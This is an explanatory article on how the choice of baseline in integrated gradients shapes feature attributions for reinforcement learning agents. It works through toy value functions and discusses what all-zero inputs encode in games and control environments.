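# Choosing baseline inputs for integrated gradients in reinforcement learning, and why zero baselines can mislead

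## What integrated gradients computes and why it needs a baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a neural network's output by comparing the input of interest with a second input, the baseline, and dividing the difference between the two outputs among the input's features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on networks for images, text and chemistry. Researchers have since applied it to reinforcement learning, where choosing a baseline is harder.

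IG is one of many feature attribution methods. These methods give each input feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the network's output. The attribution is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading attributions as causal effects. An attribution describes how the network's output depends on its input, relative to some reference. Inferring what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world requires further assumptions.

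### The reinforcement learning terms, and the other "baseline"

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. At each step, the agent's network receives a state, which is a list of numbers describing the situation, or an observation if the agent sees only part of the situation. The policy is the function that turns a state into an action or into a probability for each action. As *ReShap* (2026) points out, a policy's output depends on all the state's features jointly, which is why people want a method that separates each feature's contribution.

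Many agents also estimate values or Q-values. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the value function as the total reward the agent can expect from a state if it keeps following its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. A Q-value is the same expectation with the first action fixed. IG works on any one of these numbers. For example, one would attribute the probability or Q-value of an action to explain why a lunar lander fired its left engine, and the value to explain why the agent rates its position as good.

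In reinforcement learning, "baseline" has another meaning. In policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward, a baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the return (the total reward collected) to make its updates less noisy. Murphy covers it under variance reduction. The baseline in IG is an entire input, used only to explain a network that has already been trained. From here on, "baseline" has only the IG meaning.

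### Why the gradient alone is not enough

The simplest way to measure which features matter is to take the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the current input. But a network's output can level off as a feature changes. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a gradient-based attribution for x is zero, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

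This levelling off is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test on Inception, an image classifier, that scaled every pixel of a picture from zero to its true intensity and recorded the score along the way. For most pictures, the score had flattened by about a fifth of full intensity. The softmax, the final function that turns scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, is unlikely to fully explain this, because the flattening also occurred in pictures whose final score was well below 1. A value network could plausibly saturate in a game that is nearly won, where capturing one more piece barely changes the estimate even though the pieces already captured are the reason it is high.

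### The formula and its approximation

IG gets around saturation by collecting slopes over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Write F for the network output, x for the actual input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input (other paths are possible). The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the one-variable example, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 1/2 and the change is 2, so x receives an attribution of 1, which is the function's entire increase.

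Code replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so nonlinear.

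### Completeness

The attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is completeness, and the proof takes one line. The first step is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the second is the chain rule:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

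Completeness gives attributions the same unit as the model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the size of an attribution is the feature's share of the change in output between baseline and input, and the sign shows whether the feature pushed the output up or down. If a Q-value is 12 at the input and 5 at the baseline, the attributions sum to 7, and a feature with an attribution of 3 accounts for 3 of those 7 points.

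Completeness also gives a quick test of the approximation. The attributions should sum to F(x) − F(x′), and a large gap is a reason to increase m. What counts as large is a judgement call, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output. The test detects only numerical error, because completeness holds for every baseline, even an absurd one.

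The proof holds only if the slopes exist at almost every point of the line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example where they don't, F = max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along the line, and the function has a kink wherever they are equal, so IG is undefined. Such exact ties should be rare in a large network, but they occur easily in hand-built toy examples.

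The mathematical case for IG does not settle the choice of baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from a list of axioms that IG is unique among methods that add up gradients along a path. Later work found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument with different sets of axioms. In all of this work, the user supplies the baseline x′, and the axioms only constrain how to divide F(x) − F(x′) once x′ is chosen.

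### The same input explained from three baselines

A product of two features shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Let F = x₁ × x₂ and let the input be (1, 1), so the output is 1. F could be a crude value estimate for a spacecraft, where x₁ is the number of tanks of fuel on board and x₂ is 1 if the engine works and 0 if it does not.

With the baseline (0, 0), the line to the input consists of the points (α, α) for α from 0 to 1. The slope of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on this line and so averages 1/2. By symmetry, the slope with respect to x₂ also averages 1/2. Each feature changes by 1 between the baseline and the input, so each receives an attribution of 1/2.

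If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a full tank and a dead engine, fuel has the same value in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which stays at 1 along the whole path, so the engine receives the full attribution of 1. Sarpong and Commey work through both cases and conclude that each answer is correct relative to its baseline.

With a third baseline, (2, 0), fuel drops from two tanks to one along the line while the engine goes from 0 to 1. Fuel changes by −1 with an average slope of 1/2, so its attribution is −1/2. The engine changes by 1 with an average slope of 3/2, so its attribution is 3/2.

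| Baseline | Output at baseline | Fuel (x₁) | Engine (x₂) | Comparison being made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | with an empty tank and a dead engine |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | with the same fuel and a dead engine |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 | with twice the fuel and a dead engine |

The network and the input are the same in all three rows, and every row satisfies completeness, but fuel goes from helpful to irrelevant to harmful. No single row shows the true importance of fuel, because each measures its contribution relative to a different baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers this an advantage of the method, since an explicit baseline makes it clear what comparison is being made. That is fair as long as the reader of the explanation knows which baseline was used.

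A badly chosen baseline can also bring back the zero gradients that IG was meant to avoid. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), which is zero until the two features together exceed 2. For the input (0.9, 0.9) and the baseline (0, 0), the whole line between them lies in the flat region, so every gradient is zero and both features receive zero attribution, even though raising each of them by 0.2 would make the output positive. From the baseline (2, 2), where the output is 2, each feature receives −1. The zeros from the first baseline are accurate, since the output is the same at the input and the baseline, but they are little help in understanding what the network responds to.

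### What the 2017 paper asked of a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues base the need for a baseline on how people assign blame. When we say that something caused an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The baseline represents that absence.

First, the network's output at the baseline should be near zero. Completeness then makes the attributions add up to roughly F(x), so one can read them as a division of the output among the features without mentioning the baseline. IG doesn't require this, but without it, every attribution has to be described relative to the baseline.

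A zero output is too weak a condition, since all three baselines in the spacecraft table score exactly zero. The 2017 paper illustrates this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to fool a network. A photograph of a microscope altered in this way can score zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant would leave traces of the microscope in the explanation. The second condition is therefore that the baseline should convey no signal at all, so that whatever the attributions highlight comes from the input alone.

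For object recognition the paper recommends a black image, which contains no objects, is a valid input, and also looks empty to people. Random noise contains no objects either, but the paper prefers black on the expectation that it will give cleaner pictures of edges. For text it recommends setting the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network, to zero. No real sentence has all-zero embeddings, so the paper justifies this baseline differently, by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings and that in the limit an unimportant word has an embedding of zero.

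Zeros can also meet both conditions outside images and text. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, uses 14 networks that detect patterns in a molecular graph. All 14 classify an all-zero graph as containing no pattern, and *WOMBAT* justifies its baseline on that ground. This is a good justification because it rests on the networks' observed outputs for the all-zero input.

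### Where the two conditions stop fitting

Both conditions assume a task, such as detection, in which an input can contain nothing to detect and then scores about zero. The 2017 paper defines its network as a function with outputs between 0 and 1, so zero is the lowest possible output and means that the network has detected no sign of the class.

A value function has no such floor. Murphy describes shortest-path problems in which every step costs the agent one point until it reaches the goal. With no discounting, the value of a state is minus the number of steps left, so only the goal, the best state, has a value of zero. Murphy also describes a row of five positions with an exit at each end, where only one exit pays a reward of 1. Each step of delay shrinks that reward by a tenth, so the three positions from which the agent can still move have optimal values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Only the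 two exits, including the one that pays, have a value of zero, because no reward can follow once the episode is over. In both problems, searching for a state with near-zero value leads to one where the episode has ended.

The network may not even have learned to output zero for an episode's final state. In Q-learning, a standard way to train Q-values, the code typically gets a flag when an episode ends and sets the future value to zero without using the network's output. The updates apply to states in which the agent acted, and it doesn't act in the final state.

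If a policy outputs action probabilities, no input can make all of them near zero, because they sum to 1. With four actions, at least one always has a probability of 1/4 or higher. One can easily find a state where a particular action has a probability near zero, but another action is usually clearly better in that state, so the input is full of signal. A state where all four actions have probability 1/4 is closer to what "neutral" ought to mean here, but it fails the near-zero condition.

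Zero is still the usual baseline. Sarpong and Commey report that many gradient implementations use the all-zero vector as a fixed baseline, and the practice also appears in reinforcement learning. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2021), for example, attributes a trading agent's Q-value to a market feature by setting that feature to zero for every asset. The formula returns a number whether or not zero means "no information" for that feature. *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already rejected the zero vector for many real problems, arguing that a straight line to zero does not reflect how the features of a state actually change.

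## What an all-zero input means in images, boards and state vectors

The first step in choosing a baseline is to work out what an all-zero input means. The environment's documentation or source code can show what a zero stands for in each entry of the array that the network receives. Together, these entries describe one situation. The next step is to ask whether that situation could occur in the environment, how good it would be for the agent, and whether the zeros mean that something is absent or unknown, or instead represent a fact.

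Missingness is well defined in the game theory behind IG because a player is either in a coalition or out of it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that most networks cannot take an input with entries left out, so the user has to replace each missing entry with a number that may already mean something. Its example is a medical model that takes blood sugar as a feature. Zero is a poor way to represent an unmeasured blood sugar because it already stands for a fatal level.

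### Images, where zero usually means black

Black is a reasonable way to represent missing input in many photographs, but it fails where dark pixels carry the evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examined the choice of baseline using the image classifier Inception V4. When the network correctly recognised a killer whale, IG with a black baseline did not highlight the black parts of the whale. Black pixels do not differ from a black baseline, so their attribution is zero. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

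The article then tests several replacements, each with a drawback. The valid image furthest from the input has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input. A blurred copy looks more like missing information, but it gives more weight to fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes under blurring. Random noise matches some pixels by chance. Averaging attributions over many training images used as baselines avoids most of these problems but needs more computation.

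To compare the baselines, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the network's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random rankings. The article did not name a best baseline. Its lasting contribution is the argument that choosing any baseline involves an assumption about what "missing" means.

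Game frames can also include pixels that encode data instead of depicting the scene. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs and jumps past enemies and saws to reach a coin at the right-hand end of the level. A single frame does not show movement, so one version of the game draws two small squares in the top left corner to show the agent's velocity. The shade of the left square shows horizontal velocity, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right. The shade of the right square shows vertical velocity, with black for full speed down.

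This code represents standing still as mid-grey, so an all-black frame describes an agent moving away from the coin and falling, both at full speed, in a level with no floor, walls or visible agent. The game cannot produce such a frame because it always draws the agent in the centre. Someone who chose black as an empty input would unknowingly set two features to their extremes.

### Lunar Lander and CartPole

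Many control tasks give the agent a short list of measurements instead of an image. In Lunar Lander, the agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad by firing its engines. The documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, lists eight numbers in the agent's input and places the pad at coordinates (0, 0).

| Feature | What zero means |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | Centred over the pad |
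| Height | Level with the pad, allowing for the legs |
| Horizontal and vertical velocity | Not moving |
| Angle | Upright |
| Angular velocity | Not turning |
| Contact flag for each of the two legs | That leg is off the ground |

The source code in *lunar_lander.py*, from an earlier version of the environment, measures height from the pad plus a constant for leg length, so height zero is roughly where the lander's body sits after landing. The all-zero lander is upright and motionless at that height, but neither leg touches the ground. An episode could pass through this state for an instant, perhaps at the top of a tiny bounce.

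The code keeps a running score that falls with distance from the pad, speed and tilt, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. At each step, the agent earns the change in this score minus a small fuel penalty. The score is 0 at the all-zero state. At the start of an episode, the height is about 1.41 and the score is about −141, or lower if the craft is already moving. A good landing from the all-zero state earns about 120 points: 20 for the legs and 100 for coming to rest. A good landing from the start earns at least 260 before the fuel penalty.

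So in the all-zero state the agent has nearly succeeded, but without discounting the state's value is lower than that of a typical start, because the agent has already collected the reward for getting there. Discounting can make the all-zero state's value higher instead, since the rewards from the start lie further in the future. How good the state is therefore depends on which output one wants to explain. The easiest way to find out is to run the network on the decoded state and compare the result with its outputs on states from ordinary episodes.

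In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation lists four numbers in the state vector: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. When all four are zero, the cart is at the centre of the track, the pole is exactly upright and nothing is moving. This state is realistic because every episode starts with each number drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05, so the network has trained on many states very close to all zeros.

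The all-zero state, with the cart centred and the pole upright, is also about the best state in the task. The agent earns one point per step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the episode reaches its limit of 500 steps, and this state is the furthest from failing. Zero is therefore a poor neutral baseline for a value function, but it is more defensible for the policy. The task is left-right symmetric, so at exact balance neither push is better, although a trained network may still favour one direction.

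### Go and chess

Programs for board games usually encode a position as a stack of planes, which are grids the size of the board filled mostly with ones and zeros. The *Go* environment in PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, uses three planes. One marks the stones of the player to move, and another marks the opponent's. The third is all ones if Black is to move and all zeros if White is.

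An all-zero input represents an empty board with White to move. Black moves first in Go, so this position can only occur if Black opens by passing. The rules allow that, but *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) calls passing extremely rare for most of a game because it practically never helps. The position also favours White, who gets the first move as well as the 7.5 points that PettingZoo's default rules give White to make up for moving second. Setting the third plane to ones would give the normal opening position.

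An all-zero input can mean different things in different Go programs. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), plays on boards from 9 to 19 points wide, and one of its 18 input planes marks which locations are on the board. If that plane is all zeros, the input represents no board at all, so an analyst who had read zero as "empty board" for another Go network would be wrong to do the same for KataGo.

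In chess, the piece planes are enough to make an all-zero input an invalid position. All zeros there means an empty board, with no kings. Chess is won by trapping the opponent's king, so winning and losing are undefined without kings. The python-chess library, which implements the rules, lets a user clear the board but treats the position as invalid until at least the kings are back. A network will still return a value for the empty board, but training did not constrain that value because the board is off-distribution, unlike the inputs used in training.

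The other planes also contradict each other when they are all zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Its chess input includes planes for castling rights, the total number of moves played and the number of moves without progress. Setting all of these to zero describes a game in which no moves have been played but both players have lost all castling rights.

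Later software borrowed this design, sometimes with changes that affect what an all-zero input means. *Pgx* (2023), a library of fast game simulators, follows AlphaZero's chess encoding. PettingZoo's *Chess* does too, but it adds a plane of all ones to help networks find the edges of the board, so no position produces an all-zero input. The network input in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) marks pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent and has no plane for colour, so zero does not indicate the player's colour, whereas in PettingZoo's Go it does.

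Encodings also change between versions of the same environment. PettingZoo fixed a bug in how its Go environment records stones and later redesigned the observation, and the first version of Lunar Lander had no leg-contact flags. Anyone working out what a zero input means should check which version the agent trained on, then print an observation from a known position to confirm the interpretation.

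### Flags, empty slots and category codes

A zero in a yes/no feature normally means "no" rather than "unknown". For example, it can mean that the lander's leg is off the ground or that the chess player does not have the right to castle.

Zero means "absent" where the designers reserved it for that purpose. AlphaZero's input includes the last eight board positions, and before a game has had eight positions, the program fills the unused planes with zeros to show that there are no earlier positions. These zeros appear in every game the network played, so it could learn what they mean. Zeros in the planes for the current chess position do not mean that the position is absent.

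Driving tasks have a similar problem. The environments in highway-env give the agent a table with a fixed number of rows, one per vehicle, and fill any spare rows with zeros. They also offer a "presence" column that distinguishes spare rows from real vehicles. If the table gives other cars' positions and speeds relative to the agent's own, a row of zeros without this column would describe a car in the same place as the agent's, moving at the same speed. A zero in the presence column shows that the row is empty.

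Even properly marking a car as absent gives the agent information. An empty lane is usually good for a driver, but not knowing whether the lane is empty calls for caution. Setting the whole table to zero also removes the agent's own car, which cannot happen while it is driving.

What zero means in a category code depends on how the programmer numbered the categories. Minigrid, a family of small grid worlds, describes each tile with three numbers, one each for object type, colour and door state. In Minigrid's source code, object 0 is "unseen" and object 1 is "empty", so an all-zero tile is one that the agent cannot see. This is close to the "unknown" that a baseline should represent, but colour 0 is red and door state 0 is open. If the programmer had started the object list with "wall", the all-zero view would have been solid wall. The agent's direction is also a category, and its codes, 0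 to 3, all stand for actual headings.

Many networks instead use one-hot codes, which give each category its own entry and put a 1 in the entry that applies. All zeros then means that no category applies, which never happens in a real input. *WOMBAT* sets the weights of its molecular networks by hand, so they handle this well. An atom whose features are all zero neither sends nor receives messages within the network, so the output is the same as if the atom were not there. This holds only if none of the constants added inside the network are positive, which training does not guarantee.

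### Normalisation moves zero

So far zero has meant zero in the environment's own units. Many agents never receive those units. A common training set-up keeps a running mean μ and a running standard deviation σ for each feature and passes the network

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A normalised value is zero when the raw value equals the mean, so an all-zero baseline at the network's input represents the average observation from training. Normalisation turns a raw zero vector into −μ/σ, which is usually not zero.

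Suppose, for illustration, that a lander's height has a running mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and that each leg flag has a running mean of 0.3. An all-zero input to the network then represents a craft well above the pad with each leg 30% in contact with the ground. The raw all-zero state from the earlier table, at pad height with both legs off the ground, becomes −1.25 for height and about −0.65 for each leg flag. The network and the agent's behaviour are the same in raw and normalised units, but an all-zero vector represents a different state in each.

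When state vectors are normalized by subtracting the mean, a zero baseline represents the mean state. This has the advantage of being ordinary, at least when each feature is considered separately. But the mean need not be a possible state. In a lander task, it mixes landers in flight with landers on the ground, so a leg-contact feature that is always 0 or 1 can have a mean of 0.3. The mean also depends on the agent's training history. An agent that spent much of its training hovering will have a different mean from one that often crashed early, so a zero baseline compares the two agents with different situations.

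In the forum thread *Default observation values for non present features*, a user of CommonRoad, a toolkit for research on automated driving, reports that features of absent vehicles took constant non-zero values, which changed with the trained model but not with the traffic scene. These values were all 0.0 in the models' normalised inputs, and converting 0.0 back into raw units gave a different number for each model.

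Multiplying or dividing an input by a constant doesn't change what zero means. By default, highway-env divides each measurement by a fixed range, so a position of 5 becomes 0.05 and zero stays zero. Lunar Lander's angular velocity needs multiplying by 2.5 to give radians per second, which also leaves zero unchanged. The meaning of zero changes only when the code subtracts something. Dividing pixel values of 0 to 255 by 255 keeps black at zero, but rescaling them to run from −1 to 1 puts mid-grey there. In CoinRun, this rescaling would change what the zero baseline represents from moving left and down at full speed to roughly standing still.

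*Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, an online demonstration of IG on a Lunar Lander agent, lets the user choose between a zero baseline and a running average. On raw observations, these baselines give quite different comparisons. If the agent had trained on normalised observations, and the running average were the mean used by its normaliser, both baselines would represent the same state. A raw state chosen as the baseline for such an agent must first be normalised with the statistics saved from training.

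The table below shows what an all-zero input decodes to in each case. A state is "neutral" if it is neither especially good nor especially bad for the agent and does not favour one action.

| Encoding | What all zeros means | Can it occur? | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, zero = black | A black picture | Yes | Often, but not where dark pixels are evidence |
| CoinRun frame with velocity squares | Full speed left and down, with no level or agent visible | No | No |
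| Lunar Lander, raw | Still and upright at the pad, legs not touching | For an instant | No, the landing is almost complete |
| Lunar Lander, normalised by running mean | Average of the training states, with legs partly in contact | No | Roughly, but it depends on the training history |
| CartPole, raw | Cart centred, pole upright, nothing moving | Yes | For the choice of push, but not for the value |
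| Go, three planes | Empty board, White to move | Yes, if Black passes first | No, it favours White |
| Go, KataGo's planes | No board | No | Undefined |
| Chess piece planes | No pieces, so no kings | No | Undefined |
| AlphaZero's history planes | No earlier position | Yes, early in a game | Yes, it means "absent" |
| Spare vehicle row with a presence flag | No vehicle there | Yes | Not quite, since an empty lane is good news |
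| Minigrid tile | A tile the agent cannot see | Yes for one tile, but hardly for the whole view | Close to "unknown" |
| One-hot category | No category applies | No, unless the designers reserved it | Only if the network treats it as absence |

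## How a zero baseline changes the explanation

An example small enough to work by hand shows what happens when zero describes a nearly finished landing. Suppose a lander's state has three features. Height h and downward speed v each run from 0 to 1, and leg contact c is 1 if the legs touch the ground and 0 if they do not. Suppose also that the agent's value network has learned exactly this function:

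$$V = 100 - 40h - 60v(1-h) + 10c$$

Value falls with height, as it would with discounting, because the landing reward is further away. It also falls with speed, and speed reduces it more near the ground, where there is less room to brake. Leg contact adds 10 points. The function is invented and much simpler than a trained network, but its integrals can be calculated exactly.

The state to explain is (0.5, 0.5, 0), a lander halfway down and falling at half its top speed. Its value is 100 − 20 − 15 = 65.

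### Four baselines worked in full

IG needs the slope of V with respect to each feature:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial h} = -40 + 60v, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial v} = -60(1-h), \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial c} = 10$$

The **all-zeros baseline, (0, 0, 0)**, represents a motionless lander at pad height with its legs just off the ground, where V is 100. On the straight line from this baseline to the input, h and v both equal 0.5α and c stays at 0.

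$$\mathrm{IG}_h = 0.5\int_0^1(-40 + 30\alpha)\,d\alpha = -12.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = 0.5\int_0^1 -60(1 - 0.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = -22.5$$

Contact does not change, so its attribution is 0. The attributions sum to −35, which is 65 − 100. Compared with a lander about to touch down, this one loses 12.5 points for being higher up and 22.5 for falling.

In the **landed** state, (0, 0, 1), V is 110. Height and speed follow the same line as before, and V's slopes in both do not depend on c, so their attributions are unchanged. Contact drops from 1 to 0.

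$$\mathrm{IG}_c = (0 - 1)\int_0^1 10\,d\alpha = -10$$

The sum is −45, or 65 − 110. The explanation now includes a third complaint, that the legs are not on the ground.

**Start of the episode, (1, 0, 0).** V is 60. On the line, h = 1 − 0.5α and v = 0.5α.

$$\mathrm{IG}_h = -0.5\int_0^1(-40 + 30\alpha)\,d\alpha = +12.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = 0.5\int_0^1 -60(0.5\alpha)\,d\alpha = -7.5$$

Since the start, the lander has gained 12.5 points by coming down and lost 7.5 by picking up speed, for a net gain of 5 (65 − 60).

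When the baseline is a typical moment in flight, (0.8, 0.6, 0), V at the baseline is 60.8. On the line from the baseline to the input, h = 0.8 − 0.3α and v = 0.6 − 0.1α.

$$\mathrm{IG}_h = -0.3\int_0^1(-4 - 6\alpha)\,d\alpha = +2.1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = -0.1\int_0^1 -60(0.2 + 0.3\alpha)\,d\alpha = +2.1$$

The sum is 4.2, or 65 − 60.8. This lander's state is slightly better than usual, and its lower altitude and lower speed each account for half of the difference.

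| Baseline | V at baseline | Height | Speed | Contact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 100 | −12.5 | −22.5 | 0 | −35 |
| Landed (0, 0, 1) | 110 | −12.5 | −22.5 | −10 | −45 |
| Episode start (1, 0, 0) | 60 | +12.5 | −7.5 | 0 | +5 |
| Typical flight (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 60.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 0 | +4.2 |

All four rows are correct, but each explains the state's value relative to a different baseline. Someone who computes the first row because zero was the default may misread it as the reason the agent values this state at 65.

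### A feature at its baseline value always gets zero

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's change from the baseline, so contact receives 0 in three of the four rows even though the network gives it 10 points.

This matters more for features that the agent works to bring to zero. Suppose a second lander has stopped in mid-air at (0.5, 0, 0), where V is 80. From the all-zero baseline, height receives −20 and speed receives 0, even though stopping is the main reason this lander is better off than usual. From the typical flight state, height receives +6.6 and speed receives +12.6. Good control often means holding tilt, drift or a pole's angle near zero, so a zero baseline tends to hide what a skilled agent has achieved.

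The same blind spot hides dark objects when the baseline is black, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) also describes. Changing the baseline only moves the blind spot. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applies IG to a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection, with the mean state as the baseline. All three variables show little importance near the centre of the system's range of motion. The formula would produce this result close to the baseline even if the network depended heavily on those variables there.

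### The signs depend on how good the baseline is

From the all-zero baseline, the attributions for any airborne state (h, v, 0) are

$$\mathrm{IG}_h = h(-40 + 30v), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = -60v\left(1 - \tfrac{h}{2}\right)$$

With h and v between 0 and 1, neither attribution can be positive, however well the descent is going, because the zero baseline compares every airborne state with the best state. The agent rates this state slightly above both the start of the episode and a typical moment in flight, but someone who sees −12.5 and −22.5 could easily conclude that it rates the state as poor.

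The baseline also changes how the features rank by absolute attribution. Speed ranks first when the baseline is all zeros, height ranks first when it is the episode start, and the two tie when it is the typical flight state.

For a policy, the explanation depends on how likely the action is at the baseline. Suppose an agent fires its main engine with probability 0.7 in the current state and 0.9 at the baseline. The attributions then sum to −0.2. Firing is still the most likely action, but the explanation is mostly about why it is less likely than at the baseline. If the baseline probability were 0.1, the attributions would sum to +0.6 and look like reasons to fire.

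Even a black image can produce a substantial output, which is another reason to run the network on the baseline first. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave a black image to DETR, a network that finds objects in pictures, and it returned bounding boxes and class scores. They defend the all-zero baseline by arguing that people and networks both read image content from pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. But they use the network's actual output for the black image as the reference for its outputs, rather than assuming it is zero. This method also works for a lander, although the argument about pixel values does not apply to height or leg contact.

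### The line can cross states that never occur

Another problem with the landed baseline is that its line passes through a state no simulator produces. The halfway point is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which describes a lander in mid-air, falling, with half a leg contact. The invented formula still gives this state a sensible value, but training does not constrain what a real network outputs there.

To see how much this can matter, add a term to the value function:

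$$V' = V + 60\,c\,h$$

In this toy task, the legs touch the ground only when h is 0, so the product ch is zero in every state that can occur. V and V′ therefore agree on all of those states, and ordinary play cannot distinguish them. Both give 65 at the input and 110 at the landed baseline. But c and h are both above zero on the line between the input and the baseline, so the extra term adds 15 to height's attribution and subtracts 15 from contact's.

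| Function, from the landed baseline | Height | Speed | Contact | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | −12.5 | −22.5 | −10 | −45 |
| V′ | +2.5 | −22.5 | −25 | −45 |

The zero baseline makes height appear helpful instead of harmful because the calculation depends on outputs in states the lander can never reach. The other three baselines avoid this particular problem because c stays at 0 along the lines from them to the input.

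An all-zero baseline has the same problem whenever an all-zero input is impossible, as with a chessboard without kings, because the line then starts outside the training data. Goh and colleagues object even to black images for this reason, calling them statistical outliers for most pretrained classifiers. Sarpong and Commey list baseline sensitivity and inputs that fall outside the data distribution among the common ways attribution methods fail. Other paths can avoid some impossible states, but they need their own justification.

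### Completeness does not detect a bad baseline

In every row of both tables, the attributions sum to V at the input minus V at the baseline. They would also do so with an absurd baseline such as (0, 0, 5), a landed craft with a contact flag of 5. V is 150 at that baseline, and the attributions are −12.5, −22.5 and −50, which sum to 65 − 150 = −85.

Cui and Fan criticise the usual tests of explanations, which remove parts of the input or assume that the model is always right. They prefer to measure the error between an attribution and the quantity it is meant to explain. This helps compare approximations from one baseline, but with exact integrals the error in the total is zero for every baseline here, including the absurd one, so the choice of baseline needs some other justification.

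### Changing the encoding can change the explanation

Normalisation can change which state an all-zero input represents, so two versions of the same agent can receive different explanations. Suppose the lander's code subtracts 0.8 from height and 0.6 from speed before passing them to the network, and the network's first layer is adjusted to compensate. The agent's value estimates and actions stay the same. But an all-zero input now represents the typical flight state, so the attributions from a zero baseline change from −12.5 and −22.5 to +2.1 and +2.1.

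Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixels running from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same images with pixels running from −1 to 0. If the shift is m, the second network needs only a change to the constants in its first layer:

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^{\mathsf T} m$$

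The two networks have the same weights, and their outputs and gradients are identical for corresponding images. But with an all-zero baseline, IG gave them different attributions. Zero is the darkest pixel value in the first encoding and the brightest in the second, so IG compared the digit with a black image for the first network and a white image for the second. When the researchers instead used the lowest pixel value in each dataset as the baseline, the baseline was black for both networks and the attributions matched.

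They then made that baseline fail too, by adding a fixed picture to all the images rather than shifting every pixel by the same amount. The picture was first a checkered pattern and later a hand-drawn cat, and they again adjusted the first layer to compensate. A uniform baseline at the lowest pixel value no longer corresponded to the original black image, so the added picture appeared in the attributions. With the cat, the drawing seemed to be part of the reason for recognising a digit.

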